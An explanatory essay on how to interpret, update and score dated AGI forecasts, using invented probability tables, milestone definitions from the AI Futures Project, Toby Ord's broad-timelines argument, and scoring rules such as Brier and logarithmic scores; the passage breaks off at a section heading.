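# Why dated AGI forecasts attract attention, and how to evaluate and update them

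## What a dated AGI forecast says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and definitions vary in how much they require. A timeline forecast is a set of probabilities for when AGI or another defined AI milestone will arrive. Such forecasts come from heads of AI companies, academic researchers, hobbyist and professional forecasters, and a few small groups devoted mainly to making them. Most readers see the forecast shortened to a calendar year.

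Since the spring of 2025, the forecast year has often been 2027. Much of this goes back to *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a dated story in which AI overtakes people at all cognitive work during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The authors' median dates were later than 2027. Then, on 5 November 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Five days later, the AI Futures Project replied to that report with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.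 Should they be?* (2026) described the alarm that followed, and added that even among people who fear an AI takeover, the consensus is that the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

### What can stand behind "AGI by 2027"

A newspaper report that an expert "expects AGI by 2027" may refer to any of five statements, which commit the expert to quite different claims.

The plainest dated forecast gives a probability of AGI by a certain date, such as "there is an 18% chance of AGI by the end of 2027". The year may just be the one an interviewer asked about, so someone who answers 2% and someone who answers 90% can both appear in an article about AGI and 2027.

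A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. Someone whose median is the end of 2027 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never.

The most likely year, or mode, is the year with the highest probability, which can still be quite small. If a forecaster spreads belief over thirty years, the top year may well have a probability of only 8%.

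A scenario is a detailed story of one possible course of events, so it needs dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their scenario as one of many possible futures.

Finally, some AGI dates are company goals. A firm that announces it will build AGI by the end of 2027 is telling its staff and investors what it is working towards. Its managers may privately put the chance at 30% and still think the target useful, since a deadline that everyone is sure to meet does little to hurry anyone. Unless the firm also states a probability, readers can check whether it met the target, but they have no forecast to evaluate.

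Company statements mix the most likely date for AGI with possible and nearly certain dates. In the essay *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, quotes two remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to come in 2026–2027. A month later he wrote that AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would possibly exist by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. A reporter could summarize either remark as "AGI by 2027". The January remark gives 2026–2027 as the most likely period, perhaps with more than half of the total probability. The February remark gives no probability for 2027 and is confident only about 2030.

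### One forecast, worked through

Take an invented forecaster who, at the start of 2027, writes down what will count as AGI and then gives these probabilities for its arrival:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 16% | 34% |
| 2029 | 12% | 46% |
| 2030 | 9% | 55% |
| 2031 | 7% | 62% |
| 2032 | 6% | 68% |
| 2033–2040 | 17% | 85% |
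| Later or never | 15% | |

The forecaster gives AGI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, which is higher than for any other single year. That makes 2027 the most likely year, but the forecaster still thinks it 82% likely that AGI will not arrive then.

The median date is in 2030, because the cumulative probability rises from 46% at the end of 2029 to 55% at the end of 2030. It crosses 50% around June if the added 9 percentage points are spread evenly over the year. The forecast has no average date, because part of the last 15% is assigned to "never", which can't be averaged with dates.

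The mode and the median differ because the distribution is skewed. A forecast can't place AGI in the past, but a chip shortage, a method that stops working, a war or a law could delay it by any number of years. Probability is therefore concentrated in the earlier years and declines slowly over the later ones, which puts the median some years after the mode.

A short, fair summary of this forecast could give the dates by which the forecaster's probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, which here are 2028, 2030 and about 2036. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* proposed this format, modeled on the score ranges that American colleges publish for their applicants. Giving three dates is clumsier than saying "2027", but it is much closer to what the forecaster believes.

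Which period looks most likely depends on whether the forecast is grouped by year or by some other unit. In the invented forecast, the two years 2027–2028 have a combined probability of 34%, the same as the four years 2029–2032. Ord describes Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. The median was 2030, the 10% date was 2027, and the 90% date was after 2050. Ord then grouped the same probabilities by American presidential term, which gave 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for all later terms combined. The next term was therefore the most likely, even though the most likely single year was in the current term. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, but that does not change the point about grouping.

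Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. One person says the world could change within a few years, while another says it is more likely to take ten or twenty years than a few. Both statements can be true of a single forecast, and Ord says both are true of his.

### Why a scenario is not a forecast of its own details

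A scenario is less likely to come true in full than any one of its claims, but readers tend to treat the whole story as the prediction. Suppose a scenario makes ten claims, each with a 70% chance of being right. If the claims were independent, the chance of all ten coming true would be 0.7^10, or just under 3%. In practice, one claim being right often makes the next more likely, so the true figure would be higher, though still far below 70%.

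Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible *at that level of detail*. On major questions, such as the timing and whether the AIs would share human goals, they wrote roughly what they thought most likely. They also had to fill in details, such as what specifically the AIs wanted. For that, they picked one hypothesis, which Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

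He also pointed out a problem with the obvious way to write such a story, which is to ask at each step what will most likely happen next. If each month carries a 3% chance of some wild event, then in any given month the most likely outcome is that nothing wild happens, and an author who always picks the most likely outcome will write a story with no wild events. But the chance of going two years without one is 0.97 to the 24th power, or about 48%, so at least one wild event is slightly more likely than not.

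Delays work the same way. Suppose AGI needs two successive breakthroughs, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking four. One year is both the most likely and the median duration for each breakthrough, so a writer who forecasts step by step would predict AGI in two years. But there is only a 36% chance that both breakthroughs take one year. There is a 48% chance that one of them takes four years, for a total of five, and a 16% chance that both do, for a total of eight. The median total is therefore five years, three years later than the step-by-step forecast, even though that forecast makes no mistake about any single step.

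Forecasters who use computer models can also confuse one summary date with another. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the modal year, the median date, and the arrival date with median parameters. The last comes from running the model once with every input set to its middle value, while a true median comes from thousands of runs with varying inputs. The group notes that these two dates can differ widely, and a reporter can mistake any of the three figures for "the prediction".

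### The milestone changes the date

So far the meaning of AGI has stayed fixed. In actual forecasts it moves, and the date moves with it.

The AI Futures Project uses a ladder of milestones, the lowest relevant one being the Automated Coder (AC). The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AIs for software engineering. Lifland and colleagues place the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) roughly where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AIs. Both definitions depend on what a company would prefer if it had to choose. Because it never has to, a company could pass AC and keep employing engineers for years, and outsiders would have trouble telling that it had passed.

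The next level is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could therefore automate all white-collar work. This is what the group means by AGI. The last level is superintelligence, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes as much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An AI that has reached a harder milestone has roughly reached the easier ones too, so the chance of arrival by a given date stays the same or falls as the milestones get harder. In the November 2026 update, SAR is "likely" at some point in 2027, while TED-AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. An editor who equates AGI with SAR can therefore write that the group expects AGI in 2027, even though the chance is roughly even under the group's own definition.

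The SAR forecast is also conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown taking place. Headlines often omit such conditions, even though they affect the probability. Suppose the forecast gives 60% on that condition, and a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown big enough to push the milestone past 2027. That reader's overall probability is 0.7 times 60%, or 42%, so they can agree with the forecast about the technology and still think the milestone will probably not arrive by the end of 2027.

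Two dates for different milestones cannot be compared without a forecast of the time between the milestones. If one analyst gives 2028 for AC and another gives 2032 for TED-AI, the second may still expect AC sooner than the first does, perhaps in 2027, with a long gap before TED-AI. Something similar happened in the discussion under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. A commenter first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then rechecked his numbers and found he was close to Lifland on both milestones, with an earlier date for AC and a later one for TED-AI. Whether he has "shorter timelines than Lifland" therefore depends on the milestone. In April 2025, Lifland got his own TED-AI date of 2031 by adding a year to his date for a superhuman coder, a milestone close to AC.

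Outside this group the usage is looser. In 2023, Kokotajlo and two other forecasters estimated when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar post. Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI", and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to take the definition from an essay by Amodei before restating the prediction in a form that could be proved wrong. Redwood, an AI safety research group, gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but thought it unlikely to come true. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that existing systems already qualify as AGI.

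Ord still sees some use in the word. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the cloud by roping themselves together and packing cameras for the view from above it, even though they won't be able to name the step at which they entered it. For his own forecasts he prefers a threshold based on consequences, which he calls transformative AI. He defines this roughly as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A commenter objected that this is just as vague, since people would argue for years about whether an AI could take over. Ord agreed that it is vague, but replied that a precise definition makes the forecaster consider irrelevant details, such as whether the last 1% of remote jobs will stay with humans for reasons of legal responsibility.

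Which milestone is useful depends on the forecast's purpose. A person deciding what to do before the world changes wants a date for that change. Checking later whether the forecast was any good requires resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether the event has happened, and "doubling the rate of progress" would need a lot more work to serve as one. There is also no reason to settle on one milestone. In a November 2026 post on his site thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed several things that people may be timing: a given capability, an effect in the physical world, the moment when AI runs AI research without humans, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, an open takeover by AI, and the death of everyone. He thought all of them were worth forecasting, and their dates may differ.

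### Believing a date and planning for it

People can plan for an AGI date, spending resources now in case it turns out right, without giving it a high probability, just as they insure houses they don't expect to burn down. But people often confuse planning for an AGI date with believing in it, so anyone who prepares for 2027 seems to have predicted that AGI will arrive then.

Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it will not erupt. To see why this is a mistake, suppose an eruption would do $100 million of damage to an unprepared town. Shelters and evacuation drills would cost $5 million and reduce the damage to $40 million. Moving the town would cost $35 million and prevent all of the damage.

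If the mayor does nothing, the expected cost is 20% of 100 million, or 20 million. With shelters and drills, it is 5 million plus 20% of 40 million, or 13 million. Moving the town costs 35 million whether or not the volcano erupts. Shelters and drills are therefore the best choice, even though the volcano probably won't erupt, in which case the 5 million will have prevented no losses. They remain the best choice at any probability between about 8% and 75%, above which moving the town is better. The mayor can therefore decide without knowing whether the volcano will erupt, and a 20% chance justifies some precautions but not all of them.

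In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people should hold a broad distribution over AI timelines rather than short or long timelines. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, so in his view anyone who adopts a narrow range is assuming that they see more clearly than equally able peers. The experts' own distributions are also wide. Ord's has a median of 2038, with a 10% date 3 years away and a 90% date 100 years away.

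He argues that uncertainty does not entitle a government to pick whichever credible date suits it. Nor can anyone wait for the uncertainty to clear up, since that will probably happen only when the event is near and it is too late for useful measures. He wants governments, universities and civil society to do more to hedge against an early arrival, when the world is least ready. But he also thinks that people who already work on AI risk may have drifted from hedging against an early date to betting on one. If transformative AI comes in 2035, it may come from different companies and different technology, under a president nobody can predict today, and plans based on present conditions will be a poor fit. Slow projects such as founding a research field or training students would by then have had time to produce results. His example is a book, which takes about five years to have an effect.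 He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

That figure depends heavily on the distribution used. In the invented forecast above, the five years from the start of 2027 contain 62% of the probability, so the book keeps 38%. It might still be worth writing if the next best option were poor enough. Ord published the essay in March 2026, before the November updates, so a reader who has since moved a long way towards early dates can't use his 80%, even if they accept his argument.

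The most substantial reply under the essay accepted Ord's broad distribution but rejected much of what he concluded from it. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He held that work aimed at early dates has more leverage, because less will have changed by the time it is needed and because early AGI is more dangerous. He also thought such work would stay fairly useful if AGI came late, more useful than work aimed at late dates would be if AGI came early. Ord favors slow projects because their results compound, as with Giving What We Can, the charity pledge he co-founded in 2009, which has since drawn more than 10,000 people. The two therefore differ mainly over how much good a year of work does in each kind of future. Forecasting timelines can't resolve that disagreement. The commenter's five-year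 probability is also 50% to Ord's 20%, but part of that gap may exist only because the first figure is for automated AI research and the second is for transformative AI.

Mowshowitz gave SAR in 2027 a somewhat under 50% chance, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate, and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He wrote that a plan is bad if it presumes more time than that, or if it presumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they do not. On the invented distribution, a plan that works only if AGI comes in 2027 has an 82% chance of failing, and a plan that works only if it does not come that year has an 18% chance. The 18% may still be the worse risk, because people relying on that plan would meet AGI unprepared and have no time to make another.

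## How a timing forecast should move, and how it can be scored

Suppose 2027 ends without AGI. The invented forecaster, who gave it an 18% chance of arriving that year, now has to write a new forecast. Assume there was no other relevant news, so AI systems improved about as fast as the forecaster expected and no war or law slowed their development.

### A year without AGI

The forecaster crosses out 2027, which leaves 82% of the original probability, and divides every remaining entry by 0.82 so the total is 100% again. The chance for 2028 rises from 16% to 19.5%, and the chance for 2029 from 12% to 14.6%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 55% to 45%, because removing the 18 points for 2027 leaves 37 points, which are then divided by 0.82. The median date moves from June 2030 to about July 2031.

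A newspaper could truthfully report that the expert had pushed AGI back by a year. Yet the expert has not changed their mind about anything. Both forecasts come from the same set of probabilities, and anyone could have worked out the later one at the start of 2027. Repeating the step for further years without AGI gives this:

| No AGI by the start of | Chance in the coming year | Chance by the end of 2030 | Median date |
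|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 55% | June 2030 |
| 2028 | 20% | 45% | July 2031 |
| 2029 | 18% | 32% | late 2032 |
| 2030 | 17% | 17% | 2035 |
| 2031 | 16% | (deadline passed) | 2037 |

As years pass without AGI, the median moves later by more than the time that has passed. It is about three and a half years away at the start of 2027 and six and a half years away at the start of 2031. Each year without AGI rules out some of the cases in which it was easy to build, so cases in which it takes decades or never comes make up a growing share of those left. The median moves more slowly in a forecast with no long tail. For example, a forecast that gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2031 has a median in the middle of 2029. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, the median moves by only six months, to the end of 2029, and the remaining wait gets shorter.

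*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) gives an everyday version of the problem. A tourist reaches a bus stop at 11:30 p.m. There is a 60% chance that the route still runs this late. If it does, a bus will come before midnight and is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals. At first, the chance of a bus is 60% overall and 10% in the next five minutes. If L is the initial overall chance, n the number of intervals and i the number that have passed without a bus, the overall chance becomes L(n − i)/(n − iL), and the chance for the next interval becomes L/(n − iL). By 11:45, the overall chance falls to 43%, while the chance for the next five minutes rises to 14%. At 11:55, only one interval is left and both chances are 20%.

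A geneticist told Falk and colleagues about a morning when his dean might phone between ten and eleven. When the phone hadn't rung by half past ten, he thought it less likely that the dean would call at all. He was also more nervous about putting the next bottle of fruit flies to sleep, since a call would interrupt him and the flies would wake up and escape. Both reactions were correct. Similarly, if 2027 passes without AGI in the invented forecast, the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 falls from 85% to 82%, while the chance for the coming year rises from 18% to 19.5%. The rise doesn't last, because the forecaster put less probability on each later year, whereas the tourist's intervals are all equally likely.

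An event's hazard rate is the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose a forecaster puts this at 20% for every year. The chance that the event has still not happened after t years is then 0.8^t, which reaches one half at t = 3.1. Because the rate never changes, the median is always 3.1 years away. A forecast made at the start of 2027 has a median of early 2030, and one made at the start of 2037 has a median of early 2040. A forecaster may therefore be consistent even if their date moves back a year every year, which people often mock AGI forecasts for doing.

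Ten years without AGI would still be evidence against that forecaster, because at 20% a year the chance of going that long without it is only 11%. By 2037, anyone who had considered a lower rate possible should therefore give that rate more weight.

### When the yearly chance is unknown

Suppose a forecaster starts by thinking the hazard rate is equally likely to be 20% or 5% a year. The chance of the event in the first year is then 12.5%. The probability of ten years passing without the event is 11% at the higher rate and 60% at the lower one, so ten such years shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of more than 5. The forecaster now gives the lower rate a probability of 85%, and the chance for the next year falls to about 7%.

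*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report for the grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving, applied this reasoning to AGI with a range of possible rates. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and afterwards heard only how much work went into the field each year and that nobody had built AGI yet.

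Laplace's rule of succession is an old tool for such problems. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and initially assumes that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). Davidson uses this rule to get a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, assuming there was none by 2020. But with n = 0, the formula gives an implausibly high 50% chance that the researchers of 1956 would build AGI in their first year.

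Davidson preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If it is 1 in 300, the yearly chance after n failures in his basic version is 1/(300 + n), which falls only from 0.33% to 0.27% over 65 years and gives a 4% probability of AGI by 2036. The fall is small because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns very little from 65 years without it. A forecaster whose first-year chance was one half would have to come down to 1.5%. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence for a low probability by 2036. A low probability has to come mainly from the first-year chance, which the forecaster picks partly by comparison with other ambitious technologies and partly by judgment. Davidson's own weighted estimate for 2036 was 8%, and other settings he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

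He also tried counting trials by the amount of research or computing power instead of calendar years. When he defined a trial as a given percentage increase in the computing power behind the largest AI systems, his central estimate rose from 4% to 15%, because he expected that power to grow quickly. Under this definition, if a year of very fast growth such as 2027 contains many trials, reaching its end without AGI is stronger evidence than a year without AGI was in the 1970s. Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems can already do and meant his result as a starting point for updating, so the 8% is not a forecast for anyone who has followed the field since 2021.

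### Changes a forecaster can expect

At the start of 2027, the invented forecaster can work out what the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 will be a year later. If AGI arrives in 2027, which the forecaster gives an 18% chance, the probability will be 100%. If it doesn't, and there is no other news, the probability will be 45%. The weighted average is 0.18 × 100% + 0.82 × 45% = 55%, which is the forecaster's current probability.

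Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and every coherent probability for a fixed deadline has it. It still holds when other news arrives. A forecaster may expect to learn a great deal next year, but the possible upward and downward revisions have to balance on average. Someone who expects their figure to average 65% a year from now already has reason to say 65% today.

The rule concerns the average change in a forecast, but people often quote it more loosely, as a rule about direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026*, a post that tracks how several people's dates moved, says that "Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update." (A Bayesian revises probabilities by the rules of probability theory.) The invented forecaster can predict the direction quite well, since the figure for 2030 has an 82% chance of going down. The average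 change is still about zero, because a likely fall of 10 points balances an unlikely rise of 45. The post does apply the idea sensibly. Seeing how others had updated gave its author a sense of which way their own view might soon move, and the author took that as a reason to move now.

The rule does not hold for medians. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in 2028 and a 40% chance of happening in 2040. The median is 2028. If a reliable source will reveal the true year tomorrow, tomorrow's median will be either 2028 or 2040, and the weighted average of those is late 2032. Today's median would still be 2028 if the late date were 2090, because the median doesn't depend on how late the late cases are. In the invented forecast, there is an 18% chance that AGI arrives around the middle of 2027, and otherwise the median moves to July 2031. The weighted average of those dates is about November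 2030, nearly five months after the present median. The forecaster can therefore expect their median to move to a later date, but has no reason to change it in advance.

So to tell whether a forecaster has changed their mind, a reader should first work out what the old forecast implies once the years that have passed without AGI are ruled out. If, at the start of 2028, the invented forecaster gives 35% for arrival by the end of 2030, the year passing without AGI explains the drop from 55% to 45%, and the other ten points need another explanation. If the forecaster still gives 55%, they have become more confident in an early arrival, even though the number is the same.

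### Testing for too much movement

Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2021) turns the rule about averages into a test. The tester needs only the forecaster's sequence of probabilities, and doesn't have to know what news the forecaster saw or what it should have meant.

The test compares movement with the fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. Uncertainty at probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who updates correctly, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. To see why, suppose a probability goes from p to q. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)], which simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). Since q equals p on average, this averages zero. In the invented forecast for 2030, the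 expected movement over 2027 and the expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.044.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2030 a 50% chance in January, 20% in June after a disappointing model release, and 60% in December after an impressive one. The movement is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, but uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24. This suggests that the forecaster overreacted to at least one of the releases.

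One such path proves little, though. In the 2019 working version of their article, Augenblick and Rabin show that a correct updater's movement averages 0.25 on a question that starts at 50% and eventually gets a definite answer. They prove that such an updater has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true limit is nearer to 1.31. Even by the lower figure, the forecaster would have to repeat the swing from 50% to 20% to 60% more than five times before the record alone became good evidence against them.

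A single path can't establish that a forecaster moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who wins the election unless he makes a gaffe. A sensible observer raises his chance of winning slightly every quiet day, so if he does win, the observer has moved in the same direction throughout without making a mistake. Similarly, if AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2030, the probabilities in the invented forecast fall every year, from 55% to 45%, 32%, 17% and 0%. Their total movement is 0.08, against a fall in uncertainty of 0.25. The large jumps that raise the average movement occur only if AGI arrives. A critic who sees several downward revisions in a row therefore can't conclude from the pattern that the forecaster was slow to admit an error.

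The test becomes useful when applied to many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% too much movement in people's forecasts of geopolitical events. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will move their forecasts too much after routine model releases and too little after a real change in the trend. These errors could partly cancel out in a measure of total movement.

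Careless reporting also looks like overreaction. If someone's real belief stays constant but their stated probability varies randomly around it with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, each new report adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the expected movement. After 50 weekly reports, this adds up to 0.25, which equals the total expected movement for a question that starts at 50%. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) ran into this problem when applying the test to AI agents. It also used a related check of whether an agent's current probability predicts the next change in it. If high probabilities tend to rise further, the agent is becoming entrenched, and if they tend to fall back, it has been overreacting. Noise distorts this check too, because an error in one report affects the change before it and, with the opposite sign, the change after it.

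Forecasters who publish only an average date are harder to test than those who also publish a range around it. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if nothing limits the possible outcomes, any sequence of expected values could come from someone who updates correctly, because a tiny chance of an extremely distant date can offset a large swing. A stated variance provides a scale for judging those swings, since a correct updater's average movement has to match the average fall in variance.

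Uncertainty about the date should also shrink on average, although it can sometimes grow. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its forecast for the Automated Coder, the group answered that it should in expectation, "or else we're messing something up". But if the evidence pointed to a later date, the group might become less confident, because the probability would spread over more years. The invented forecast widens slightly in this way. Its 25% and 75% dates are about eight years apart at the start of 2027 and nine years apart after an empty year.

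### Adding up the stages of a story

Many timelines consist of stages, such as automating coding, then research, then everything else. Suppose there are three, and each independently takes one year with a chance of 50%, two years with a chance of 30%, or four years with a chance of 20%. A writer who takes the likeliest length for each stage will predict three years. The full set of totals looks like this:

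| Total | Chance | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 years | 22.5% | 35% |
| 5 years | 13.5% | 48.5% |
| 6 years | 17.7% | 66.2% |
| 7 years | 18% | 84.2% |
| 8 to 12 years | 15.8% | 100% |

The step-by-step date comes too early, as in the earlier example with two breakthroughs. A three-year total has only a 12.5% chance, and the median total is six years. The most likely total is four years, because there are three ways for exactly one stage to take two years. Of these summaries, only averages can be added. Each stage takes 1.9 years on average, so all three take an average of 5.7.

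The error shrinks if the stages tend to be fast or slow together. If all three always take the same time, the total is three years (50% chance), six (30%) or twelve (20%), so the three-year story is the most likely outcome. Real stages are probably partly linked, since a shortage of chips would slow all of them, while a difficulty peculiar to research might not affect coding. Anyone who adds up stages therefore has to say how strongly they depend on each other, which a step-by-step story leaves out.

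The two approaches also react differently to the same news. If the stages are independent and the first is still unfinished after a year, the forecaster with the full distribution raises the median total from six years to seven. If that stage is then finished at the end of the second year, the forecaster can rule out the four-year case, and the median drops to five. The storyteller moves from three years to four and stays there, and so reports a one-year delay even though the forecaster's median is now a year earlier than at the start.

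### Scoring a probability

A forecaster can pass every test of consistency and still be wrong about AI. Augenblick and Rabin point out that their test would not detect someone who updates perfectly but has a mistaken model of how the evidence arises. Checking accuracy requires comparing forecasts with outcomes using a scoring rule.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Brier proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) while at the United States Weather Bureau, where he worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters to aim for a good score instead of reporting what they thought. His version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave twice today's figure. On the modern scale,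 the ten rain forecasts in his example scored about 0.10. A forecaster who knew only that it would rain on three of the ten occasions, and so said 30% every time, would have scored 0.21.

Forecasters do best under this score by stating what they believe. If someone believes an event has probability p but states q, their expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. The remaining p(1 − p) is the quantity Augenblick and Rabin use for uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating their true beliefs. Using the absolute gap between forecast and outcome as the score fails this condition. Someone who believes 40% would expect a gap of 0.48 if they said 40%, but only 0.40 if they said 0%.

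Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Again lower is better. Here are both scores for three forecasters who give different probabilities of AGI by the end of 2027, under one agreed definition:

| Forecast | Brier, no AGI | Brier, AGI | Logarithmic, no AGI | Logarithmic, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
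| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

If AGI does not arrive in 2027, the 10% forecaster gets the best score. The 90%, 40% and 10% forecasters gave that outcome probabilities of 10%, 60% and 90%, so it favors the 40% forecaster over the 90% forecaster by 6 to 1, but the 10% forecaster over the 40% forecaster by only 1.5 to 1. A reader who trusted all three equally beforehand should afterwards give them weights of about 6%, 38% and 56%. Non-arrival would be a serious failure for anyone who was nearly sure of AGI that year, but only weak evidence about whether the chance had been 40% or 10%. Arrival would be stronger evidence on that question, favoring 40% over 10% by 4 to 1.

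The differences between logarithmic scores contain the same information, because 2.30 minus 0.51 is the natural logarithm of 6, apart from rounding. The logarithmic penalty for false certainty also has no limit. Someone who gave 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster wins. Suppose one forecaster answers ten questions with 99.99% confidence and gets nine right, while another says 50% every time. On both the Brier and logarithmic scores, lower is better. The confident forecaster wins on the Brier score, 0.10 to 0.25, but loses on the logarithmic score, 0.92 to 0.69. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that proper rules can disagree in this way even with unlimited data, so the choice has to fit the purpose. They list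 the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open as using the Brier score and Metaculus as using the logarithmic score. For AGI dates, how heavily to penalize false certainty depends mainly on what people will do if they believe the forecast.

### Scoring a whole distribution, and one not yet due

The year 2027 is only one part of a timeline forecast, and the ranked probability score uses more of it. It applies the Brier score to the forecaster's probability of arrival by each deadline, such as the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, and adds up the results.

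Suppose AGI arrives in 2030. The invented forecaster gave the six deadlines from 2027 to 2032 probabilities of 18%, 34%, 46%, 55%, 62% and 68%. AGI had not arrived by the first three deadlines but had by the last three, so the forecaster's total is 0.81. An enthusiast who gave 90%, 95%, 97%, 98%, 99% and 99% gets 2.65, nearly all from the first three deadlines. A skeptic who gave 1%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% gets 2.54, nearly all from the last three.

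This score gives credit for coming close. A forecaster who was certain of 2029 misses one deadline and gets a 1, while one certain of 2060 misses three of the six and gets a 3. A logarithmic score based on the single year of arrival would give both an infinite penalty. The continuous version, which replaces the sum over yearly deadlines with an integral over all dates, is the standard choice in meteorology for quantities such as temperature, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. For a single-date forecast, this score is the number of years by which it missed, so one can compare forecasters who give one date with those who give a distribution. The continuous version needs a distribution with a finite average. The invented forecast lacks one, so the scorer has to stop at an agreed last deadline, such as the end of 2040.

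Interim scores can mislead, because until an event happens, whoever gave it the lowest probability is ahead, and a forecaster who gave it no chance has a perfect score. In the same example, three deadlines have passed without AGI by the end of 2029, and the skeptic leads the invented forecaster 0.002 to 0.36. AGI arrives a year later, and by the end of 2032 the skeptic has lost by a wide margin.

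A forecast can be partly scored before it is due, using the probability that the forecaster gave to AGI not having arrived by the scoring date. For the invented forecaster at the end of 2027, this is 82%, which gives a logarithmic score of 0.20. The rest of the forecast can't be scored yet. Someone whose median is 2040 has committed to very little about 2027, so what happens by the end of that year is weak evidence of their accuracy. A scorer who counts only forecasts with expired deadlines will also judge the people with early dates first, when they can only be found to have been too early. Forecasts that depend on a condition, such as no deliberate slowdown of AI, also need a ruling on whether the condition held, and they get no score if the slowdown happens.

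### What many questions add

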